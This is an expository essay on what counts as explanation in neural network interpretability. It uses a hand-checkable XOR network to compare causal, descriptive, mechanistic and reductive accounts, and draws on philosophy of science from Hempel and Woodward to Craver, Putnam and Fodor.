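# Reductive and descriptive explanation in neural network interpretability

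## What is being explained, and the distinctions in dispute

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind current image classifiers and language models. Researchers can read every number in a network and rerun it as often as they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, but they disagree about what would count as explaining a network. Some want a causal account of how its parts produce its behaviour. Others would accept an accurate description of what it represents and does, at whatever level proves useful. "Reductive versus descriptive" is a rough and misleading name for this disagreement because it combines three questions that can be answered independently: whether an account is causal, how coarse its terms are, and how much of the network it covers.

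### Weights, activations and features

A neural network consists of many small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, sums the products and a constant called its bias, and passes the total through a simple function to produce its activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as perhaps the most common such function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases automatically. After training they stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

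The same textbook walks through a network small enough to check by hand. A slightly enlarged version of it makes a good test case for claims about explanation. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and has three hidden units, that is, units between the input and the output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1)
- output y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
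|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, a function called "exclusive or", or XOR. The unit h1 holds the number of inputs that are on. That number is the right answer except when both inputs are on, where it is 2 instead of 0. The unit h2 is active only in that case, and its weight of −2 brings the output down to 0.

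The third unit is the addition to the textbook's network. Without it, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce identical hidden activations, so the hidden layer keeps no trace of which input was on. With h3 the trace is there, but its output weight is 0 and y does not depend on it. (The textbook also applies a ReLU at the output. Here y is a plain weighted sum and can fall below zero.)

Researchers usually want to know what an activation stands for. They use the term "feature" for an internal unit or direction that they take to stand for some property of the input. A direction is a weighted combination of units. In the toy network, for example, h1 − h2 equals 1 when at least one input is on and 0 otherwise, although neither unit takes those values by itself. Directions matter because single units in large networks often respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability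 for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that activates for images of cats and images of cars. One hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

The word "feature" sometimes means an item inside the network and sometimes a property of the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out this ambiguity in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* and recommend the philosophers' terms, "vehicle" for the internal item and "content" for the property. In the toy network, h3 would be a vehicle and "x1 is on" would be its content. This is debatable because h3 does not drive any behaviour, whereas in the philosophical usage that Williams and colleagues follow, a representation has the function of carrying information and so driving appropriate behaviour.

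### Changing what is inside

Someone who only observed the activations would find h3 perfectly informative about x1 and might suppose that h3 matters. Testing this requires changing h3.

Ablation means removing an internal component, or fixing its value, to see what changes. Setting h2 to 0 on the input (1,1) changes y from 0 to 2, because h2 no longer cancels h1's contribution. The same ablation on (1,0) changes nothing, because h2 is already 0 there. The result of an ablation therefore depends on which input the experimenter chooses. Setting h3 to 0 does not change y on any of the four inputs.

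Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. On (1,1), the unit h2 has the value 1. Copying that value into the run on (1,0) changes y from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1. None of the four inputs gives this output, because the patch combines h1 = 1 with h2 = 1, a pair of values that no input produces. The experiment still shows how much y depends on h2, but it also shows that an intervention can put a network into a state that it never enters in ordinary use.

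### Why the weights are not enough

The toy network has twelve parameters: six weights into the hidden units, three biases, and three weights into the output. A few sentences were enough to explain how they work together. Networks of practical size are harder to explain. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) observes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Those weights are a complete description of the computation, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, other than by pointing to the weights. Language models are larger still. According to the technology site TechSpot, a single modern one has hundreds of billions of parameters.

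Lillicrap and Kording think the full list is not compact enough. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a comparably short recipe for judging positions in Go. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) takes a more modest position, that a satisfying description is not guaranteed for every trained network, but that it seems reasonable to expect one more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values.

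Researchers also have no blueprint to consult. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but not the capabilities that come out of it. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared this to gardening, where one can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the tomato plant works.

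Behaviour doesn't settle the matter either, because networks with different internals can produce the same outputs. The sum ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) also computes XOR, and no unit in it counts anything. Sharkey and colleagues cite a less artificial case. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a method based on Fourier transforms, whereas a person might simply carry digits. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

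### What "mechanistic" is supposed to mean

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the missing account. Sharkey and colleagues describe a reverse-engineering approach in which researchers break a network into simpler parts, hypothesize what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test those hypotheses. If a test fails, they revise the hypothesis or divide the network differently. In another approach, researchers start with a concept that the network might be using and look for components that correspond to it.

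Researchers agree less about how much such explanations should achieve. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Bereska and Gavves describe a larger ambition, to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Current work falls well short of this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely a qualitative science that relies more on human judgement of experiments than on compact mathematical principles.

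*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability". Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared in public in *Circuits*, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish this work on image models from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification and which had by then attracted considerable scepticism. Researchers from the series later moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition there in 2021, comparing the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Language researchers had been analysing the insides of such models since about 2016, often by similar methods, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the eventual meeting of the two groups as a clash.

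As a result the term now has four uses, by Saphra and Wiegreffe's count. Strictly, it covers only research that finds causal mechanisms among a network's intermediate representations. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's internals. It can also simply name the community that grew up around the Anthropic work and the AI safety movement, or, at its widest, the whole of AI interpretability. Sorting research by community produces some odd classifications. A popular 2022 guide by the researcher Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a particular paper on model editing, but placed that paper outside the mechanistic camp. (Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique's first use on neural networks to two earlier papers, both from 2020.)

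Some researchers want a narrower definition than any of these, under which an explanation must give the complete causal pathway from input to output. By that standard, even the celebrated account of induction heads is incomplete. Induction heads are components of language models that help to continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same item earlier. The account leaves out how the model recognises the repetition and how it gets from the earlier item to a prediction.

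### Causal, high-level, complete

Part of the disagreement is about what is to be explained. It may be one output (why is y 0 on the input (1,1)?), one behaviour (how does the network compute XOR?) or a general capability. Sharkey and colleagues connect the rise of mechanistic interpretability with a shift from asking why a model made a particular decision to asking how it solves a whole class of problems. One can also ask why training produced these mechanisms and not others. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that the field has generally treated this question as secondary, while Lillicrap and Kording think learning is the more promising subject for both networks and brains.

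A causal account of a given explanandum is a claim about what would change if some internal variable were different. A descriptive account covers what is or tends to be the case, without making a claim about causes. Either kind can be given in terms of weights and single units or in coarser terms. For the toy network, there is a true statement for each of these four combinations.

| | Low-level | High-level |
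|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Setting h2 to 0 on the input (1,1) changes y from 0 to 2. | Changing the network's internal count of active inputs from one to two changes its answer from "yes" to "no". |
| **Descriptive** | h3 has the same value as x1 on all four inputs. | y is 1 on exactly those inputs where one of the two is on. |

The pair (h1, h2) encodes "the count" in the high-level causal statement, with (0,0) for none, (1,0) for one and (2,1) for two. The statement is therefore about a variable coarser than a single unit, but an experiment can still test it. Patching both units together from the run on (1,1) into the run on (1,0) gives y = 2 − 2 = 0, which is the network's normal answer when two inputs are on. The low-level statement about h3 is precise, but it describes only a correlation.

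The XOR statement does not count as causal here, even though switching an input on or off changes the output, because it makes no claim about anything inside the network. The strict definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe give excludes purely behavioural tests for the same reason.

Completeness is a separate matter. The XOR statement covers every output but nothing inside the network. The ablation of h2 covers one unit on one input. The formulas for h1, h2 and y leave out h3 but include everything the output depends on, so they are complete as an explanation of the output but not of the hidden layer.

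Each of these points is disputed. On causation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) objects to claims that don't match what was measured, as when researchers decode a concept from activations and report that the network computes it. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, would recover x1 from h3 without error, even though the output does not depend on h3.

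Hendrycks and Hiscott have accused mechanistic interpretability of reductionism. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that no level is more truly mechanistic than the others. They also doubt that a network has one correct decomposition independent of what researchers want to know, although people in the field often talk of carving networks at their joints.

Some researchers criticize the goal of specifying everything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports the pragmatic view that explanations are simplified models, useful to the extent that they support prediction and control. Lillicrap and Kording are more doubtful. They suspect that, for networks that do what brains do, no description short enough to communicate would work.

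## When a description explains: laws, causes and mechanisms

A description of a system can be true, and even predict what the system will do next, without explaining why. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have tried to say what else an explanation needs, first proposing laws and later causes and mechanisms. Each proposal counts different descriptions as explanations, and the toy network is small enough to show which ones.

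### Deriving an event from laws

The modern debate began with the deductive-nomological (or law-based) model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. Carl Hempel gave the model its most influential statement, partly in a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim. On their account, we explain an event by deriving it from true premises, which must include the particular conditions and at least one general law that the derivation needs. For example, a copper rod got longer because copper expands when heated and somebody heated the rod. Anyone who knew the premises beforehand could have predicted the outcome, and Hempel accepted that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure.

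Two well-known counterexamples show that this is too permissive. A flagpole 10 metres high casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun stands at 45 degrees. The shadow's length follows from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines. But the height follows just as well from the shadow's length, the angle and the same law, and nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres high. In the second counterexample, a barometer's reading falls before a storm, so one can predict the storm from it, but the reading does not explain the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, adds that a model of a rooster's daily rhythms reliably predicts the sunrise but does not explain it.

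In the toy network, h3 is like the barometer. On all four inputs, y is 1 exactly when h3 differs from x2. Given this regularity, h3 = 1 and x2 = 0 imply that y = 1. The premises are true and the derivation is valid, but h3 contributes nothing to y because its output weight is 0. The input x1 sets h3 and separately affects y through h1 and h2. A defender of Hempel could fairly object that a regularity over four inputs is not a law of nature, but by that standard hardly any statement about a single trained network would be a law, and the account would be of little use in interpretability.

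The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* identifies a gap in Hempel's theory, which deals only with logical form and requires no physical connection between the explaining facts and the phenomenon.

### Causes and interventions

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causation in terms of experiments, real or imagined. X is a cause of Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X would also change Y. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Lengthening the flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by other means, such as waiting for the sun to sink, does not change the pole, so the pole's height is a cause of the shadow's length and not the reverse. Similarly, the barometer's reading is not a cause of rain, because pushing its needle down does not bring rain.

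On this view, an explanation shows how what it explains would have been different if its causes had been different. Woodward calls questions about such differences "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, and an explanation is deeper the more of them it answers. The differences must be ones that an intervention on the causes would produce. Someone who reasons that a storm would be on its way if the barometer were falling is inferring a cause from its effect, and although the conditional is true in a sense, they have not found anything to change that would affect the storm.

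By this definition, h2 is a cause of y in the toy network and h3 is not. Ablating h2 on the input (1,0) does not change y, but h2 is still a cause because some other intervention on it does. The regularity about h3 and x2 fails under intervention. If h3 is set to 0 on (1,0), the regularity implies that y is 0, but the network still outputs 1. The equation y = h1 − 2·h2 still holds under such interventions, even for values of h1 and h2 that the network never produces by itself.

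However, Woodward's test does not require looking inside a system. Snell's law relates the angle at which light enters glass to the angle at which it continues, and it gives the correct second angle when an experimenter changes the first. It therefore explains why a beam bends by a certain amount. Craver accepts this but points out that for someone who wants to know why light bends at all, Snell's law only describes the phenomenon.

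### Mechanisms and phenomenal models

Craver is one of a group of philosophers, often called the new mechanists, who think answering this further question requires an account of parts. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For them, explaining a phenomenon means identifying the parts, what each does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon.

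Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies this to neural networks. Researchers break a network's task into operations, find the components that perform them, and then put the pieces back together in a model. Rabiza treats units as abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware, which addresses the doubt that something existing only as numbers in a program can be an entity. In the toy network, the entities would be the units and connections, and the activities would be multiplying, summing and setting negative totals to zero. The organisation matters too, because if h1 and h2 exchange output weights, the same parts give −2 instead of 1 on the input (0,1).

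In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan and Craver argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Philosophers call this the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. Kaplan defends a two-part version in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (2011). The model's variables must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those things.

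A model that fits the behaviour without such a mapping is a phenomenal model. The standard example is Ptolemy's astronomy. Its circles upon circles predict where a planet will appear in the sky, but nobody now believes they explain why the planet moves. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, describes a more recent case from neuroscience, in which features learned by a sound-classifying network predicted activity in the auditory system better than the best hand-designed model. Critics replied that there were now two systems nobody understood, the brain and the network.

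The formula (x1 − x2)² is a phenomenal model of the toy network. It gives the right output on all four inputs, although no unit computes x1 − x2. Because 0 and 1 are their own squares, the formula is equivalent on these inputs to x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, which does map onto the mechanism: x1 + x2 is the value of h1, x1·x2 is the value of h2, and −2 is h2's output weight. Both formulas give the same four outputs, so finding out which one maps onto the mechanism requires examining the units or intervening on them.

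How-possibly models, as Craver calls them, fall between phenomenal models and mechanistic explanations. They describe parts that could produce the phenomenon. A slide rule, for example, shows one way to multiply, but most people don't multiply that way. The alternative XOR network, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), is a how-possibly model of the toy network because it also computes XOR, but in a different way.

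How-possibly models can be informative about other questions. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue that language models are useful in this way for studying human language. If a model learns a grammatical pattern without an innate constraint that some linguists consider necessary for learning it, we have less reason to think the constraint is necessary, though this doesn't show that people learn the pattern in the same way.

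The distinction matters when a system produces plausible stories about itself or another system. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a project in which one network played the video game Frogger and another put its moves into words. The researchers had trained the second network on comments that human players made about their own moves. Its statements sounded like good reasons, but Grimsley concludes that they were not explanations, because they described what a person might have been thinking in a similar position rather than what had happened in the first network.

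Craver argues that even when a phenomenal model predicts well, knowing the actual mechanism gives more control. A phenomenal model summarises how a system behaves, and an account of the mechanism also shows when that behaviour would change or break down. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut, and they kept doing so after Povinelli turned the tube over and the trap no longer mattered. This is only indirect evidence about scientific models, but it is a good illustration of a rule that works until someone changes the system.

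### The Hodgkin-Huxley dispute

Philosophers have tested these views at length on the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the nerve impulse, or action potential. At rest, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane is about −60 to −70 millivolts. During an impulse it shoots up to roughly +35 and then falls below its resting value for a while. Hodgkin and Huxley worked on the giant axon of the squid, the long fibre that carries the impulse. Their main equation gives the total current I across the membrane:

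I = C·dV/dt + g_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + g_Na·m³·h·(V − V_Na) + g_l·(V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, where C is the membrane's capacitance and V its voltage. The other terms are the currents of potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. Each follows Ohm's law and is a conductance multiplied by a driving force. For potassium, the driving force is the difference between V and V_K, the voltage at which there is no net flow of potassium. The constants g_K and g_Na are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium.

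The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of that maximum is available. If n is 0.5, the potassium conductance is n⁴, or 1/16, of its maximum. Each variable changes at a rate that depends on the voltage, which produces feedback. When a stimulus pushes the voltage past a threshold, m rises quickly and sodium flows in. This raises the voltage, which increases m further. Then h falls, shutting off the sodium current, and n rises, letting potassium flow out, so the voltage drops again.

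Hodgkin and Huxley could use these equations to derive the impulse's size, shape, threshold and speed along the axon, and much else. Craver, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, calls the model an apparent "dream case" for Hempel's side, because the derivation uses laws of physics and chemistry. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that their success was no evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes over time.

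Craver thinks Hodgkin and Huxley were right. They chose n, m and h to fit their measurements. They could have used one variable for sodium, but used two because that made the curves easier to fit. They suggested a physical interpretation, in which several particles in the membrane must move into position before ions can pass, but said they had no evidence for it. Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who observed that lookup tables would have served equally well for the conductances. Biologists found the missing mechanism only when they discovered ion channels, proteins that open and close pores in the membrane. The idea was contentious at first. At the Biophysical Society's meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven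 to exist*, Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never referred to channels.

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, defends the opposite view. He points out that right after their warning, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that the permeability changes "are a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had fitted. Levy distinguishes a sketch, which has gaps that someone ought to fill, from an abstraction, which omits details because they don't matter to the question. He considers the model an abstraction. It assumes little more than many independent gates, each either open or closed, with a probability of opening that depends on the voltage. Each gate behaves randomly, but across thousands of gates the randomness averages out, so the conductance of the whole membrane changes smoothly. The factor n⁴ is then the proportion of potassium gates that are open.

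Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They found no sign of the electrical signature they would have expected if carrier molecules moved the ions across. Temperature also affected how fast the conductance rose but not its maximum, as expected if the number of gates stayed the same. In 1980 Sigworth and Neher published recordings from single sodium channels, which jumped between open and closed. The sum of several hundred such recordings resembled the current through a whole cell. This confirmed the gate picture without relying on knowledge of the protein's structure.

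Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is why the voltage rises and falls as it does, given how the conductances respond to voltage. The equations explain this by causes that an experimenter can change. Reducing the sodium outside the cell lowers V_Na, and the equations yield a smaller impulse. The poison tetrodotoxin blocks the sodium current, which amounts to setting g_Na to 0, and the impulse disappears. The second question is why the conductances respond to voltage in that way. The variables n, m and h only describe this response, as Craver says, and Levy does not claim otherwise.

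The remaining question is whether the first explanation is defective until someone supplies the second. Levy has the better case that it isn't. Knowing about the channel proteins lets us answer further questions, such as what a mutation in one of them would do, but the answer about sodium is correct whatever the gates are made of. Similarly, we can explain y in terms of h1 and h2 without describing the transistors that compute them.

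The potassium channel, however, supports Craver's caution about inferring a mechanism from an equation. It turned out to have four subunits, which matches the fourth power of n, but the subunits do not travel across the membrane as the imagined particles were supposed to. Craver calls the partial match fortuitous.

### Explanations that cite no mechanism

Some philosophers deny that explanations have to cite causes or mechanisms. The clearest examples come from mathematics. A theorem explains why the residents of Königsberg could not find a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Such a walk is possible only if at most two of the land areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did.

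A similar argument explains why the toy network needs its ReLUs. Suppose the output were a weighted sum of x1 and x2 plus a constant. To output 0 on (0,0), the network would need a constant of 0, and to output 1 on (0,1) and (1,0), it would need both weights to be 1. Its output on (1,1) would then be 2 instead of 0. Every purely linear network therefore fails at XOR, however it is built or trained. No single mechanism could explain this, because it is a fact about all possible networks of that kind.

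Optimality explanations show that a feature is the best available, given some goal and some constraints. If the toy network's three hidden units stay as they are, the output weights a, b and c must meet three conditions to give the right answers. The input (0,1) requires a = 1. The input (1,0) requires a + c = 1, so c must be 0. The input (1,1) requires 2a + b + c = 0, so b must be −2. The weight on h3 is 0 because any other value would cause errors. But this explains the weight in an actual network only if an unstated causal claim is true, namely that something, such as training or a designer, was selecting for correct answers. If the weights had come about by chance, the algebra would be the same but would not explain why they are there.

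Batterman and Rice argue for another kind of explanation in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). A crude model of particles hopping around a grid can reproduce the flow of real fluids, even though the particles in a real fluid don't move on a grid. They think the explanation lies in showing why the differences between the model and the fluid don't affect the flow, rather than in features the two share. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2014), Ross finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of neural behaviour and argues that Kaplan and Craver's framework cannot accommodate this kind of explanation.

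If someone doubles h1's incoming weights in the toy network and halves its output weight, h1 doubles and y stays the same. Multiplying the incoming weights by any positive k and dividing the output weight by k also leaves y unchanged, because ReLU(k·z) = k·ReLU(z). This identity explains why infinitely many such networks behave alike, but it is not an additional part or activity in any of them.

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, uses related ideas to argue against the mapping requirement. Neuroscientists find that many brain areas perform normalisation, which divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of its neighbours. For Chirimuuta, "normalisation" names a computation and not a biological mechanism, and different circuits may carry it out. Models of it can explain why a brain area responds as it does by showing what the computation is good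 for, such as coding information efficiently. Kaplan maintains that computational models explain only to the extent that they describe mechanisms. The contrast between computation and mechanism is less sharp in an artificial network, where the parts are themselves arithmetic operations. "h1 adds the inputs" describes both a computation and the activity of a part. Chirimuuta's point still applies to larger units of description. "The network computes XOR" describes a computation that the toy network and its rival share, without specifying which of their two mechanisms is at work.

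These examples refute the claim, which Craver himself does not insist on, that every explanation is mechanistic. But they do not replace mechanisms, because none of them explains how this particular network computes 0 on the input (1,1).

Grimsley argues that causal explanations of deep networks are probably impossible and that non-causal ones are more promising. The argument relies on Woodward's requirement that interventions be surgical. According to Grimsley, the values of units in a deep network are so entangled that nobody can change one alone. Without surgical interventions, researchers cannot establish what depends on what.

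The test case is attention, a component that controls how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. People had taken high attention weights to explain outputs. In a network that rated film reviews, Jain and Wallace (2019) could shift attention from a word like "waste" to a word like "was" without changing the rating. Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted many of the largest attention weights, also without changing the output.

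The premise about surgery is mistaken. In the toy network, h1 and h2 depend on the same two inputs, and h2 is never 0 in ordinary use when h1 is 2, but an experimenter can still overwrite h2 alone. In a deeper network, later units will respond to the change, but those responses are part of the effect that the experiment measures. This kind of intervention is also possible in large networks, because the software gives access to every activation. Larger networks allow more interventions and make the results harder to summarise, but that complexity is not a reason to think that causes are absent. In the attention experiments, researchers changed a supposed cause and the effect did not follow, so those experiments worked as causal tests.

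Grimsley also acknowledges that the alternatives have not succeeded so far. A mathematical explanation of how a network distinguishes strawberries from bananas would have to cover the fruit as well as the arithmetic. Model-based explanation doesn't obviously help either, because here the model is what needs explaining.

### How a network works and how it came to be

Mechanistic explanations of the kind Craver defends are constitutive, meaning that they explain what a system does by what its parts are doing now. A historical explanation describes how the system came to have those parts. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, draws a similar distinction for machine learning, based on what an explanation uses. A saliency map explains an output using only the trained network, while the information bottleneck method also uses the course of training to explain how well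 networks handle unseen data.

For example, the constitutive explanation of why y does not depend on h3 is that the weight on h3 is 0. Suppose someone had trained this weight from a starting value of 0.5, keeping the other weights fixed at their present values. The network would at first have given 1.5 on (1,0) and 0.5 on (1,1), each too high by 0.5. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce the error, would have lowered the weight until it reached 0, where the errors disappear.

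With this history, we can answer different what-if questions. If the training data had included only (0,0) and (0,1), h3 would always have been 0, so its weight could not have affected the error and would still be 0.5. No experiment on the finished network could reveal this, but predicting what ablating h3 will do today does not require the history. A researcher may need only the constitutive explanation to repair a network, but also needs the historical one to know whether the next network will have the same fault.

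### What a description contributes

Even a strict mechanist has to start with description. A mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, so an explanation that starts from a wrong or partial account of that phenomenon will fail, however accurately it describes the parts. For Craver, a full description of the nerve impulse covers its normal behaviour and also what prevents it, what modifies it, and how it behaves in laboratory conditions that no living animal would encounter. These details matter because two possible mechanisms may agree on the normal cases and differ on the rest. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations were useful as a description because any proposed mechanism had to reproduce the time course they specify.

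With both inputs set to 0.5, the toy network has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so it outputs 1, while its rival, which depends only on the difference between the inputs, outputs 0. One more input-output pair is therefore enough to rule out a hypothesis about the mechanism, without anyone examining the network's internals.

By-products can be useful evidence too. When a sodium channel opens, a tiny amount of charge moves within the membrane. Craver notes that this movement apparently plays no role in the cell's electrical activity, but every serious model of how the channel senses voltage has to account for it. The unit h3 is a by-product of this kind. A network without it would produce the same output as the toy network on every possible input, including 0.5, so we could tell the two apart only by describing their hidden activations.

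## Reduction: explaining a whole by its parts

Philosophers have used "reduction" for several different claims. Some are about how theories relate to each other, some about what depends on what, and some about which of two explanations is better. Explaining a system by its parts looks like a clear case of reduction, and some critics of mechanistic interpretability object to it on that ground. But an argument against one of these claims often doesn't count against the others.

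### Derivation, dependence and emergence

Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) treats reduction as a relation between theories. One theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's laws. The two theories usually have different vocabularies, so the derivation also needs bridge laws, which connect the terms of one theory to the terms of the other. The textbook example is the behaviour of gases. For a simple gas, the theory of molecules gives

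PV = (2/3)·N·E

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules and E their average kinetic energy. Temperature does not appear in this equation. The bridge law E = (3/2)·k·T, where k is a constant, brings it in, and substitution gives PV = N·k·T. It follows that pressure times volume stays the same as long as the temperature does, which is Boyle's law.

The toy network allows a similar derivation. Its low-level theory is the set of formulas for h1, h2 and y. We can use "the count is one when (h1, h2) is (1,0)" and "the answer is yes when y is 1" as bridge laws. When the count is one, y = 1 − 2·0 = 1, so the network answers yes.

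Nagel's account has two weaknesses. First, bridge laws may be only correlations, a common objection that Couch repeats in *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism*. A dualist, who thinks the mind is not physical, could agree that each type of mental state always accompanies a certain type of brain state, and so accept all the bridge laws Nagel requires without believing in reduction. Second, a valid derivation need not be an explanation, which is also a problem for Hempel's account. Povich and Craver point out in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that Boyle's law can be derived from Boyle's law together with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but this derivation explains nothing.

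Supervenience is a weaker relation than Nagel's reduction. Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones if two things cannot differ in the higher-level properties without differing in the lower-level ones. For example, two networks with the same architecture and weights, running the same arithmetic on the same input, must give the same output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) suggests that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it. This is almost certainly true, but it does not explain how the low-level facts produce the network's behaviour. Many opponents of reduction accept supervenience because it leaves this unexplained.

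"Emergence" is harder to pin down. Povich and Craver separate three meanings:

- Organisational emergence means that the whole is not simply the sum of its parts. Two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone.
- Epistemic emergence means that people cannot predict the whole from what they know about the parts.
- Ontic emergence means that the whole has properties that its organised parts do not suffice to explain, even in principle.

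XOR is organisationally emergent because the effects of its inputs don't add up. Switching on either input alone raises y from 0 to 1, so if the effects were additive, switching on both would give 2, but the network gives 0. This kind of emergence isn't mysterious. Povich and Craver are suspicious only of ontic emergence, which they think seems more plausible than it should because it shares a name with the other two kinds.

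Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines another variety of emergence, which comes close to describing large networks. A property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the lower-level facts, but only by simulating the system step by step. The toy network's behaviour isn't weakly emergent, because it can be predicted by counting the active inputs. Usually the only way to find out exactly what a large language model will output is to run it. Its weights and input still determine its output probabilities, so weak emergence is consistent with supervenience.

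### The square peg

Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) contains the best-known argument that lower-level explanations can be worse even when they are correct. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg, slightly less than an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. Someone could in principle deduce this from the positions of all the atoms and the laws of physics. Putnam thinks that such a deduction would either not be an explanation or be a terrible one. The argument has roughly these steps:

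1. A good explanation of a fact brings out the features that matter to it.
2. What matters here is that the peg and the board are rigid and that the peg's cross-section fits inside the square hole but not the round one.
3. The atom-by-atom deduction buries these features among a vast number of details that make no difference.
4. So the geometrical explanation is better, although the deduction contains more information.

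The geometry also applies to pegs of wood, steel or any other rigid material. A square peg 15/16 of an inch wide has a diagonal of about 1.33 inches, so it won't fit through a one-inch circle whatever it is made of.

Elliott Sober replied in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999) that the physical account is still an explanation, even if it is not the one we want. Some people may prefer generality and others detail, and Sober sees no objective rule that makes generality better. This seems right as a reply to Putnam's strongest claim. Putnam's example still shows that adding true details can make an explanation less useful for a given question. But it gives no reason to ignore the atoms altogether, because the geometry applies only while the peg stays rigid. An explanation of why a peg of warm wax squeezes through the round hole would have to include the physical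 properties of wax.

### Many ways to compute XOR

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) argues against reduction of Nagel's kind. The "special sciences" are all the sciences other than basic physics, such as psychology and economics. Fodor's argument runs as follows:

1. To reduce a special science to physics, we need bridge laws linking each of its kinds to a physical kind.
2. Many of its kinds are multiply realised, which means that very different physical arrangements can belong to the same kind. People can pay with banknotes, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque.
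3. A list of all these arrangements is not itself a physical kind, because physics has no laws about that assortment.
4. So the bridge laws don't exist, and the special science does not reduce to physics.

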